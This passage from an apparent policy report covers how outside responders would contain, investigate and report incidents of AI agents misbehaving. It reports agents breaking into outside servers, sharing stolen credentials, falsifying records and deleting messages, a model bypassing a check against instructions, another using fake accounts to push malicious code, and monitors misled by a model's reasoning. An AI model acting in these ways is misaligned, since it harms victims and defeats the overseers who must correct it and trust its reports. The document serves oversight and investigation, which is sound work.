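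Ending the agent's run may not be enough. One of OpenAI's agents found credentials for Hugging Face and shared them with the rest, so stopping that agent alone would have achieved little. Amazon Web Services (2026) advises its customers to list every account and key that an AI system creates, assess what damage each could do to the business, and give each a human owner. It also advises them to record who will cancel each one, how, and how they will check that the cancellation worked. Staff also have to look for anything the agents left behind, such as notes to other agents or a copy of a model running where nobody monitors it.

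The right containment measure depends on what the agent did. The NSA (2026) lists unsanctioned network activity, removal of sensitive data and break-ins as examples of control incidents. Cutting the agent's connection stops the first, but it doesn't recover data the agent has already copied elsewhere, and only the owner of an altered server can repair it. In July, Hugging Face protected itself by locking the agents out, but they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems for another six days.

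Some users cannot simply switch a system off. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a power company that uses a vendor's AI assistant to help run the grid. Somebody corrupts a document that the assistant relies on, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. The grid has to keep running while the vendor and the operator work out who is responsible for what. The paper recommends judging such systems partly by how quickly an incident is contained after it is detected, and installing them with a way to roll back and a human approval step.

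An outside responder can help these users and the owners of breached servers, who may have no specialists. For the developer, the main benefit is a second opinion on whether the activity has stopped.

### Warning those affected

Coordination with affected parties is eighth on the agencies' list, after recovery. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train and test agents, which partly explains the order, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that a company can wait until it has recovered before warning affected parties.

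A company should send a first warning as soon as it has identified a plausible victim, even if it doesn't know the cause. The victim needs to know when the agent was active and which addresses and accounts it used, and needs a phone number for someone who can answer questions. Xiyue has officials decide between hours 24 and 48 whether to give technical details to the affected software's maintainers, which is too late if an agent is already exploiting the flaw.

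Only the developer knows where its agents went, so it has to supply the list of victims. A responder can find the right person to contact at each one, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI always managed to do. The responder can also alert other customers of a shared supplier and ask victims to save their logs before they clean up their systems.

For wider announcements, Xiyue sensibly sorts information by who needs it. The public should learn whether access to the model is paused, who is investigating and when to expect the next update. Evaluators and officials should see much more, but only people working on a fix should get details that would let someone repeat the attack. If the event may involve another country, officials should use an existing technical channel before publicly blaming anyone.

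### What to keep, where and for how long

Amazon Web Services warns that many customers lack the records an AI investigation needs, and adds, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." In November, NIST still listed evidence collection as an area for future work, so a responder needs its own list of evidence to collect, and the one below is a reasonable start.

| Evidence | What investigators use it for | Who should hold it |
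|---|---|---|
| The exact model version, its settings and its tools | Rerunning the incident | The developer, in sealed storage |
| Prompts and full transcripts, including written reasoning | Establishing what the agent did and why | The developer, with a copy for the responder in serious cases |
| The test environment and any storage that agents shared | Finding routes out and messages between agents | The developer or the outside tester |
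| Monitoring alerts, with the staff's response to each | Establishing when the company could have known | The developer, with an early copy for the responder |
| Network and login records | Checking the transcripts | The developer and the victim, separately |
| Staff messages and decisions about pausing or restarting | Finding organisational causes | The developer's lawyers, under an order that stops deletion |
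| The victim's logs and copies of affected disks | Measuring the damage | The victim, or a responder if the victim has nowhere safe |

The developer will resist handing over model weights, and a responder should hesitate to accept them, because holding them would make it a target for thieves. It is easier for the developer to keep the files and give the responder a cryptographic fingerprint of each one on the first day. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file, and the code changes if anybody changes the file. The fingerprints would help the developer answer another question from SANS, which asks organisations whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files or could only say they had found no evidence of tampering.

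Fingerprints don't show that the set is complete, or that an agent hadn't falsified a file before it was fingerprinted. A responder should therefore also ask for a count of all runs in the period and compare it with the records of computing time, which the company needs for its own accounts.

Rules on how long to keep evidence vary widely. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems' automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, but that duty is not yet in force. A draft US rule on cyber incidents proposed two years. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agreed to keep documentation of a serious incident for at least five years.

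Six months is too short a time to keep ordinary agent transcripts, because Anthropic's fourth break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. A safer minimum would be one year for all transcripts and five years for anything connected with a known incident. Transcripts can contain victims' data, so keeping them longer increases the privacy risk. To limit that risk, the responder should delete its own copies when its work ends and leave the originals with the developer.

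### When stopping a model destroys evidence

Containment and investigation can conflict. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that the developer discards after each run, because it gives agents fewer places to leave things for one another. But discarding a machine also deletes its files, unless the developer has copied them first. OpenAI lost the agents' earlier messages in a similar way when it replaced its package store.

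Restricting a model after an incident creates a different problem, because it can prevent investigators from rerunning the model's decisions, as happened with the research model that OpenAI restricted. At Anthropic, such reruns overturned the company's first explanation.

Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, summarises the federal response stage as collecting evidence and "then" shutting the activity down. That order is good advice for an agent confined to a sealed test, but bad advice for one inside a hospital's network. The developer can often avoid choosing between preserving evidence and stopping the agent by cutting the agent's network access and freezing its machine instead of deleting it. Freezing preserves the machine's memory and files and prevents the agent from acting further. If the developer can't do this quickly, it should stop the agent and accept the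 loss of evidence.

The developer can then withdraw the model from use without destroying it. Storing it is easy, since a two-trillion-parameter model's weights, at two bytes each, take up about four terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The better reason to delete the model is that someone could steal it or it could escape again during a rerun. The developer can reduce both risks by keeping the copy offline, requiring two people to approve each use, and running it only against simulated targets. The responder should have a say before anyone deletes the copy.

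The AI Act requires a developer to inform the authorities of a serious incident with a high-risk system before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. Like the duty to keep logs, this rule is not yet in force, and it would not cover a research model in a test. A responder could write the same rule into a contract.

### Deciding when to resume

OpenAI's restart on 7 July is a warning because staff could not tell from fixing one flaw whether the agents would look for another. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find misconfigurations and weaknesses, and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them.

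A company that wants to resume could start with a few runs, have a person watch them, and write down in advance what would make it stop again. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. This makes it harder to blame an engineer who was trying to meet a deadline.

Developers' own safety policies may not help much with the decision to restart. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) compared such policies with China's four-phase framework for emergencies and found that their core structure matches the prevention and monitoring phases. A restart belongs to the later phases. An outsider can check the repair, ask what else the agents tried, and put any disagreement in writing. Xiyue would have every report record such disagreements, along with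 who made each decision and why.

### The CERT Coordination Center

Computer security has had an outside coordinator since 1988. On 2 November that year Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. University researchers analysed the worm and wrote fixes within days, but many sites had disconnected to protect themselves and couldn't receive the fixes over the network. Later that month the Pentagon's research agency funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now called the CERT Coordination Center, to give people a known contact for future incidents.

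The centre cannot order anyone to act. When a researcher reports a software flaw, the centre's staff confirm it, work out which companies' products contain it, and bring those companies into a private online case. The companies prepare their fixes, and the centre publishes a note that shows how each of them responded. Its standard policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. This deadline gives the centre most of its influence, because a company that ignores the report will be named in a public note about a flaw it hasn't fixed.

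Carnegie Mellon added an AI Security Incident Response Team in late 2023, but its best-known public work concerns flaws rather than live incidents. In January 2024 the centre published a note on a flaw in graphics processors from several manufacturers. The flaw let one program read data left behind by another, which could include parts of somebody's conversation with a language model. In April 2025 the centre published a note on weaknesses in the safety rules of chatbots from several developers. In each case, a single affected company would have had little reason to contact all the others.

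This experience would transfer well to tracing an unknown agent or warning the customers of a shared test builder. The 45-day deadline would not transfer well, because when an agent is inside somebody's server, the developer needs to respond within the hour. The centre also has no way to make a developer respond.

### Oil-spill response organisations

US law is stricter about oil spills. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, equipment should have reached the scene in about five hours under the oil industry's local response plan. The response barge was out of service for repairs, and the equipment took more than twice that long to arrive. About 11 million gallons of oil escaped.

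Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. It requires owners of tankers and of many oil facilities to have a response plan and to secure, "by contract or other approved means", enough private people and equipment to deal with a worst-case spill as far as practicable. They must also name a person, available at any hour, with full authority to start the response. Oil companies founded the non-profit Marine Spill Response Corporation to supply this capacity, and commercial firms compete with it. The Coast Guard classifies responders by how much oil they can recover and how fast, and takes part in regular exercises, some unannounced.

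The government keeps its authority over the response when contractors do the work. A federal coordinator, usually a Coast Guard officer for spills at sea, can direct the whole response, and a federal fund can pay if the polluter won't. The law also protects responders from most claims over damage they cause while helping, unless they are grossly negligent.

The 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout showed that much of this preparation existed only on paper. BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed equipment to recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day, about eight times the peak flow from the well, but skimming vessels recovered roughly 3 per cent of the oil. The plan also listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live in the Gulf. The contracts were for cleaning up oil on the surface, while the well kept flowing a mile down for 87 days. Afterwards, oil companies set up a separate organisation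 with equipment to cap deep wells.

An AI responder that copies the contract could still repeat BP's mistake. The incident will continue if the responder can clean victims' servers but nobody has practised stopping the agents. The contract should therefore specify what both sides do in a worst case, such as a thousand agents active inside three outside organisations at once. It should also settle confidentiality terms, accounts and a secure place to work.

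Oil companies can share responders because big spills are rare and seldom coincide. But AI incidents seem to cluster, as they did in the summer of 2026, and one mistake by a shared supplier could cause several at once. SANS asks organisations whether they have rehearsed two or more severe incidents in the same week. A shared AI responder would need to rehearse this with several clients.

### Advice, contracts and orders

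The weakest arrangement is advice on request, in which a company or victim chooses whether to call the responder. A standing contract is stronger because it obliges the developer to call in defined circumstances and the responder to arrive within a set time. The strongest arrangement gives somebody outside the company the authority to make it stop a model or a test.

| Arrangement | How it fails | Signs of failure |
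|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | The company calls late or not at all, and the responder starts without access | The responder learns of incidents from the press; days pass between detection and the first call |
| Standing contract | The capacity exists only on paper, several clients call at once, or the responder fears losing a client | Missed arrival times in unannounced drills; queues; a responder that never recommends a pause |
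| Authority to order a halt | Officials act too late or on poor evidence, the company can't carry out the order, or companies hide incidents to avoid one | Orders that come after the damage; quick reversals; agents still active after an order; a sudden fall in reports |

Advice on request costs little and suits victims, who can't know in advance that they will need help. It suits developers less, because the companies that most need advice may be the least inclined to ask for it. Outsiders can also easily miss that a company needed advice and didn't ask.

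A contract removes that choice, and drills show whether the capacity exists. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, warns that few organisations are ready for AI failures. In-Q-Tel's staff run exercises to practise for them. A drill for a standing contract should include a call at three in the morning and a request for real transcripts.

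The authority to order a halt is the hardest power to design. Xiyue would let experts diagnose the event but leave the decision to accountable officials, because a halt may cut off hospitals or businesses that did nothing wrong, and technical knowledge isn't enough to decide whether that harm is acceptable. This division seems right, and it also helps the responder get information, since companies would share less with an adviser who could shut them down.

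Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a developer that refuses. These powers cover models on the EU market, so they might not apply to an internal research model like the one in the Hugging Face attack. It is not clear that any US official has an equivalent power.

Officials with the power to halt a model may not use it in time. The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX immediately after its second fatal crash, on 10 March 2019, but it waited three days, by which time China, the EU and many others had done so. Officials may also halt a model on a false alarm, and the company that runs it will then be slower to report the next event. An order that lapses after, say, 72 hours unless officials justify an extension would limit the damage from a mistaken halt.

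An order is also useless if the company can no longer obey it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) covers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results. If agents are running on machines that the developer doesn't control, officials would have to send the order to the cloud companies that own the machines, so those companies should take part in the drills too.

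Until a law grants such authority, a standing contract could provide a weaker version. The developer would promise to pause the affected tests for up to 72 hours when the responder asks, and to publish its reasons if it refuses.

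## Finding the cause: access, methods and skills

Investigators have to find out why an incident happened, because the right repair depends on the cause. The blog post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes its own monitoring code. If the model did this by mistake while speeding up a program, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it did this to escape monitoring, it would find a way round the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

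### What an investigation has to establish

METR published a proposal for such investigations in late July 2026, just before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The agreement included most of METR's questions about the agents' behaviour, but not those about the behaviour's origins. According to The Decoder, the omitted questions were whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned fix would reliably address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts.

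A responder could work from five questions:

1. What happened, in what order, and which agents did it?
2. What does the agents' written reasoning show, and does it fit their actions?
3. Did the agents conceal anything, and from whom?
4. Which conditions in training, testing or use produced the behaviour?
5. Would the planned fix change those conditions?

Alarming behaviour by a model can have a fairly harmless explanation, as closer investigation showed in ten cases reviewed in the blog post. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers had planted false, defamatory text about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception, but the model had mistaken the text for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore. The post distinguishes mistakes, in which a model does harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which a model knowingly goes against the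 user's intentions. Investigators can also wrongly accept a harmless explanation, as Anthropic did in July when it believed its models' claims that they thought everything was simulated.

### Five levels of access

The table ranks METR's requests for access roughly from what a company will give up most easily to what it will resist most.

| Access | A question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
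| Complete transcripts and test environments | Did any agent consider telling a human? |
| Interviews with staff | What did the people who restarted the tests know at the time? |
| Running the models | Would the model have stopped if the evidence had been clearer? |
| Searching the training data | How often did similar behaviour occur in training, and did training reward it? |
| Retraining with parts of the data removed | Would the model still behave this way without that part of its training? |

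The investigators at OpenAI had the first two levels of access, and Anthropic planned to give METR the third as well. Transcripts are the minimum because every other method starts from them. Interviews also help investigators interpret the transcripts, since only staff can explain how they selected the files and what the systems were supposed to do.

METR proposes searching training data by having an AI model label it according to written instructions, so that investigators can count earlier incidents of the same kind. Anthropic ran a similar search itself after its break-ins. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from training, but the rate didn't rise as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward such reasoning.

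The last level is an ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is the best test of a cause in training, but retraining a frontier model is very expensive. Investigators could repeat only the final stage of training or use a smaller model, though the result might not apply to the original. In related work, Anthropic added more alignment training, and biased reasoning fell on a test it had held back from training. This is evidence that the extra training helps, but it doesn't show what caused the behaviour.

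A responder should ask only for the access it needs to answer its questions. For the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the transcripts and a conversation with the engineers who ran the test might be enough. To judge whether a retrained model is safe to redeploy, the responder needs at least to run it.

### Sixty-six years of reading

The investigators at OpenAI ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Assume an average of 2 million tokens each and a person who reads 330 tokens a minute, or about 250 words:

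- 1,300 transcripts × 2 million tokens = 2.6 billion tokens
- 2.6 billion tokens ÷ 330 tokens a minute ≈ 7.9 million minutes, or about 131,000 hours
- 131,000 hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year ≈ 66 years

Three investigators would need 22 years each to read all 2.6 billion tokens. Even one transcript would take a person about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, so AI has to do much of the reading. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, a model could in principle read them all in six and a half minutes.

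Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole set twelve times, each time for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. The model marked relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then studied the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators had no time to read much of what the searches found about large joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks. By then human attention was the limit, so faster machines would not have helped much.

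People should spend that attention on three kinds of material: the passages the AI rates as most serious, the key decisions of the most influential agents, and a random sample that no AI has chosen. The random sample is the easiest to skip when time is short, but it is the only one that can reveal what the AI has overlooked.

### Putting events in order

A timeline shows who knew what when, and it can rule out explanations. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for instance from a dated reply from a website. They estimated the times of the other actions by spacing them evenly between these moments.

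To test the method, the investigators hid known times, estimated each one from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the actual time. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Because known times tend to cluster, the tests mostly covered stretches where estimating was easy. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and their estimates were within a few minutes of the exact times. An error of a few minutes hardly matters in the history of a four-day campaign, but it could reverse the order of a discovery and the first message about it.

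Investigators can also check the timeline against the victim's records. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, which investigators could match to the developer's transcripts.

### What a sample of 100 messages can show

In their last test for missing transcripts, the investigators at OpenAI searched for the authors of 100 random messages, not counting shared files, and found a definite or likely author for 99. (The breakdown in their report adds up to 101, so one of the counts is slightly off.)

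The best estimate is therefore that 1 per cent of the messages came from agents missing from the transcripts. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about 5.4 per cent. With around 63,000 such messages on the board, the missing agents could have written from at most a few dozen to about 3,400. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity, which is slightly more than the sample alone can support.

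In 93 cases the search also found the exact action that produced the message. By the same reasoning, the transcripts recorded between 86 and 97 per cent of these actions, which fits the investigators' overall estimate of a little over 90 per cent.

A sample this small is likely to miss anything rare. Suppose that 63 of the 63,000 messages, or one in a thousand, came from a small group of agents whose transcripts the company had left out. A random sample of 100 messages would have about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of including even one of those 63. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the investigators would have needed to sample about 3,000 messages.

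A sample of any size would have missed some activity, because the investigators drew it from one message board. It couldn't show agents that only read the board or used other channels, and some agents did share files elsewhere. It also couldn't show messages that agents had deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.

The result also depends on how hard somebody searches. In an earlier sample, 15 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators' AI traced three of them to their writers in the transcripts the investigators had at the time, but OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. Both counts still pointed to a large gap. A responder should run a similar test whenever it has a record that the company didn't select.

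### Testing rival explanations

An explanation is worth testing if it predicts something that competing explanations don't. The same blog post describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that was given a small programming task. An automatic check blocked its work because the program already contained many errors. In 13 per cent of runs, Kimi bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors.

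If Kimi was cheating to avoid work, it should have cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said that the errors didn't need fixing when the researchers asked it to consider the situation as an outsider, but it never did. The researchers then checked for a cover-up by letting Kimi choose how closely a reviewer would look at its work. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating than after honest work. They concluded that Kimi was lazy and found no substantial evidence that it was hiding anything, though it might have recognised the review test or failed to understand it.

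Investigators who can run the model can change one detail at a time and see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. That suggests the model had assumed it had permission without checking, which a developer can address more easily than indifference to permission.

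Asking a model why it did something is less reliable. Claude Mythos 5 was readier to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) met a similar problem after its own incident. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the test in which this happened. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

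Running the same test on several models can help separate the model's contribution to an incident from the test's. UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 79 runs with other models. If the conditions were otherwise the same, the open internet connection alone can't explain what Mythos 5 did.

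Testing whether a fix works is harder. In a rebuilt hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explains their better behaviour. Investigators could run versions of a test that differ only in how realistic they look. If the newer models behave worse as the test becomes more convincing, the fix is less effective than the developer believes.

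### Organisational causes

METR's questions are mostly about models, so a responder has to add questions about the company. Aviation investigators often use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision, and the wider organisation. Under this system, the unsafe acts in the attack on Hugging Face are the agents' break-ins, and the conditions include the broken tasks and the shared package store. Supervision covers the decision to restart the tests after the outage. The organisational category is almost empty because outsiders don't know what deadlines or staffing contributed to that decision.

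OpenAI's own account did little to fill that gap. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the company's report for not reflecting on its decision making and safety culture. Detection is one obvious subject for such reflection. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

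Investigators should also examine the choice to turn safeguards off. Both companies disabled filters against hacking for their tests, as is standard, because the filters would have blocked the tasks. Anthropic later found that such filters would have stopped its three main incidents. Investigators should ask who has to confirm that a test is sealed before anyone disables the filters, and whether that person can delay a launch.

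Interviewers should speak to staff separately and compare their answers with messages written at the time. People remember a decision differently once they know how it turned out. Asking about a similar test that went well also helps, since a habit present both times may not be the cause.

### When a model reads its relatives' transcripts

Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them about an attack that agents running on it had taken part in, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

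They did catch ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Searches for falsified records also missed some cases, including a falsification by the agent that had started the main message board.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the case. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the plan.

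Anthropic found the same problem when it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor related to the model it checks might be especially easy to mislead, since it may accept the same bad arguments.

Several checks would reduce the risk:

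- **Planted cases.** Investigators insert transcripts with known misbehaviour and count how many the AI finds. If it found 40 out of 50, the 96 falsified transcripts it found at OpenAI would suggest a true total of about 120. Real cases may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the total could be higher.
- **A second model from another developer.** People then read the passages on which the two disagree.
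- **Actions without reasoning.** One search covers only what the agents did, so that their excuses can't influence the result.
- **Random human reading.** Somebody reads passages that no AI has selected.

A company won't want to send its transcripts to a competitor for the second check. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model would be somewhat less capable. Its assessment might still not be independent, because Järviniemi and colleagues found similar invalid justifications in models from other developers.

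### Skills, and how to test them

No single profession covers all this work. A security analyst may never have edited a model's transcript and rerun the model on it, and a machine learning researcher may not know how to interview an engineer who is afraid of losing their job.

| Skill | What the team needs it for | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on language models | Rerunning incidents and testing rival explanations | Find the cause that an examiner has built into a model |
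| Knowledge of training | Searching training data and judging ablations | Explain a behaviour of a model whose training data are public |
| Digital forensics | Tracing break-ins, stolen credentials and altered files | Reconstruct a staged break-in with some false records |
| Statistics and data handling | Samples, timelines and error rates | Estimate what is missing from an incomplete dataset |
| Interviewing and human factors | Finding out why people made their decisions | Question role-players who give conflicting accounts |

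Exercises are the best way to start, because the examiner knows the right answer. The blog post suggests giving a team two models that take the same bad action, one knowingly and one by mistake. It describes a rough trial in which each model had to repay a friend. One model had secret instructions to send the money to an address that differed from the friend's by a single letter. The other was given the wrong address everywhere the friend's address appeared, so it sent the money there in good faith. A competent team should incriminate the first model and clear the second in its report. Finding misalignment in both models would show the team to be as unreliable as finding it in neither.

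When a team publishes its methods after a real case, others can test its work. Wijk and colleagues published their search patterns, the errors in their timeline and many of their AI analysts' mistakes. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 break-in. A new team could analyse that transcript and compare its own conclusions with the company's.

Accreditation for AI investigators could come later. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre already assures companies that respond to cyberattacks, and accredited testing laboratories have to compare their results with those of other laboratories. An early scheme for AI investigators could do harm by standardising methods that nobody has properly tested, but it could still require candidates to pass a blind exercise every year and, preferably, publish the failures.

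Hiring is the harder problem, because most people who understand how developers train frontier models learned it by working for those developers, which can usually pay more than a nonprofit or a government. The team at OpenAI had only three people, and METR had to bring in one of them from Redwood under contract. A responder could keep a list of vetted researchers at universities and other institutes who are free to join an investigation at short notice. It could also recruit experienced investigators from security or aviation and teach them about models, which is probably quicker than waiting for people who know both investigation and models. Borrowed staff need regular exercises together, or they will spend the first days of an incident learning each other's tools.

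### Can outsiders understand the systems?

Developers can reasonably object that only their own staff know how these systems work. At OpenAI, outsiders needed staff to explain how the company had assembled its datasets, and an OpenAI researcher helped them examine nearly 19 million further entries in the package store. Without that help, they could easily have mistaken an infrastructure quirk for a decision by an agent.

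But insiders have less of an advantage in explaining why a model behaved as it did than in knowing how a system works. The outsiders showed that OpenAI's early transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. In July, Anthropic's staff misread their own models despite having full access to them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) deals with a different question, but it reports that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about much of the evidence.

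Outsiders can also bring experience that a company's staff lack. An engineer who has seen only one company's agents may mistake a common failure for one specific to that company, or the reverse. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from agents inside AI companies.

The objection is therefore a good reason to include company staff in the investigation, much as the NTSB does with manufacturers. The staff should explain the systems and correct factual errors, and the investigators should record any technical claim they had to take on trust. If a conclusion depends on such a claim, the investigators can ask the company to demonstrate it on a running system.

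## Keeping investigators independent of the company

Company staff should take part in an investigation because they know the systems, but somebody has to make sure they don't control it. The word "independent" is too vague to help with this. METR took no fee for its work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI set the dates, collected the transcripts and could remove text from the report. People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the investigation was independent. Independence is easier to check if it is split into six parts.

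| Part | What to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who picked the investigator, and could the company have picked another? | The letter of appointment; the names of other candidates |
| Payment | Who pays, and could the findings affect the amount or the next contract? | The contract and accounts, including free use of models |
| Scope | Who decided the questions, dates and systems, and who can widen them? | The agreed terms, next to what the investigator first proposed |
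| Access | Who holds the evidence, and who can end the visit? | The clause on ending the agreement; a log of requests and refusals |
| Editorial control | Who has the final say over the published text? | The clause on redaction and comments |
| Ties | What personal, financial or ideological links exist? | Signed declarations from investigators and their managers |

An outsider can check the first five if the investigator publishes the paperwork. Ties are harder to check because the outsider has to rely on what people declare, and few people would think to declare a friendship.

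A weakness in one part of the arrangement matters less if another part makes up for it. Having the company pay for the investigation does little harm if the company can't choose the investigator, end the work early or influence the next contract, but it is a serious problem if the company can do all three.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to letting such evaluators in. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), he promised them desks, badges and access to training and safety procedures. They could also publish key findings, including "the access they received or didn't receive", without editorial control by Anthropic.

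An embedded team could start investigating an incident within hours instead of waiting for a contract, because it already has accounts and knows how the systems fit together. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but it is true that OpenAI had never released the main model in the attack.

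On 18 September more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, put their names to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). This open letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make a reward depend on the findings.
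2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on their funding even then.
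5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories want embedded evaluators to assess both models and significant incidents of real-world harm. Their five conditions cover most of the six parts but let the company choose the evaluator, so a company could meet all five and still pick the organisations it expects to be most lenient. Some signatories work for organisations that a company might embed, including METR, though everyone signed in a personal capacity.

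On the day the letter came out, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be an embedded evaluator, a role in which Accenture would struggle to meet the first condition. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it and Anthropic had set up a joint group to bring Claude to large companies. A firm that earns money when its clients adopt Claude has a reason not to alarm them. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see.

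METR's team started work at Anthropic in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The company can still make them redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's own test of independence, which is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally.

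Two publications from 5 November show what these terms allow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The accompanying assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from this assessment, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know that they can't check much of what METR concluded.

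Embedded evaluators have a further problem when an incident occurs, because they may have reviewed the safeguards that failed. METR's *Updates* mentions that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. METR published that work in March 2026, and four months later Anthropic found the first of its break-ins. An investigator might reasonably ask whether METR's exercise should have covered the tests in which the break-ins happened, and METR is the wrong body to answer that. The embedded team should help preserve evidence and explain the systems, while a second organisation leads the investigation.

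### Is METR too close, too small and too easy to remove?

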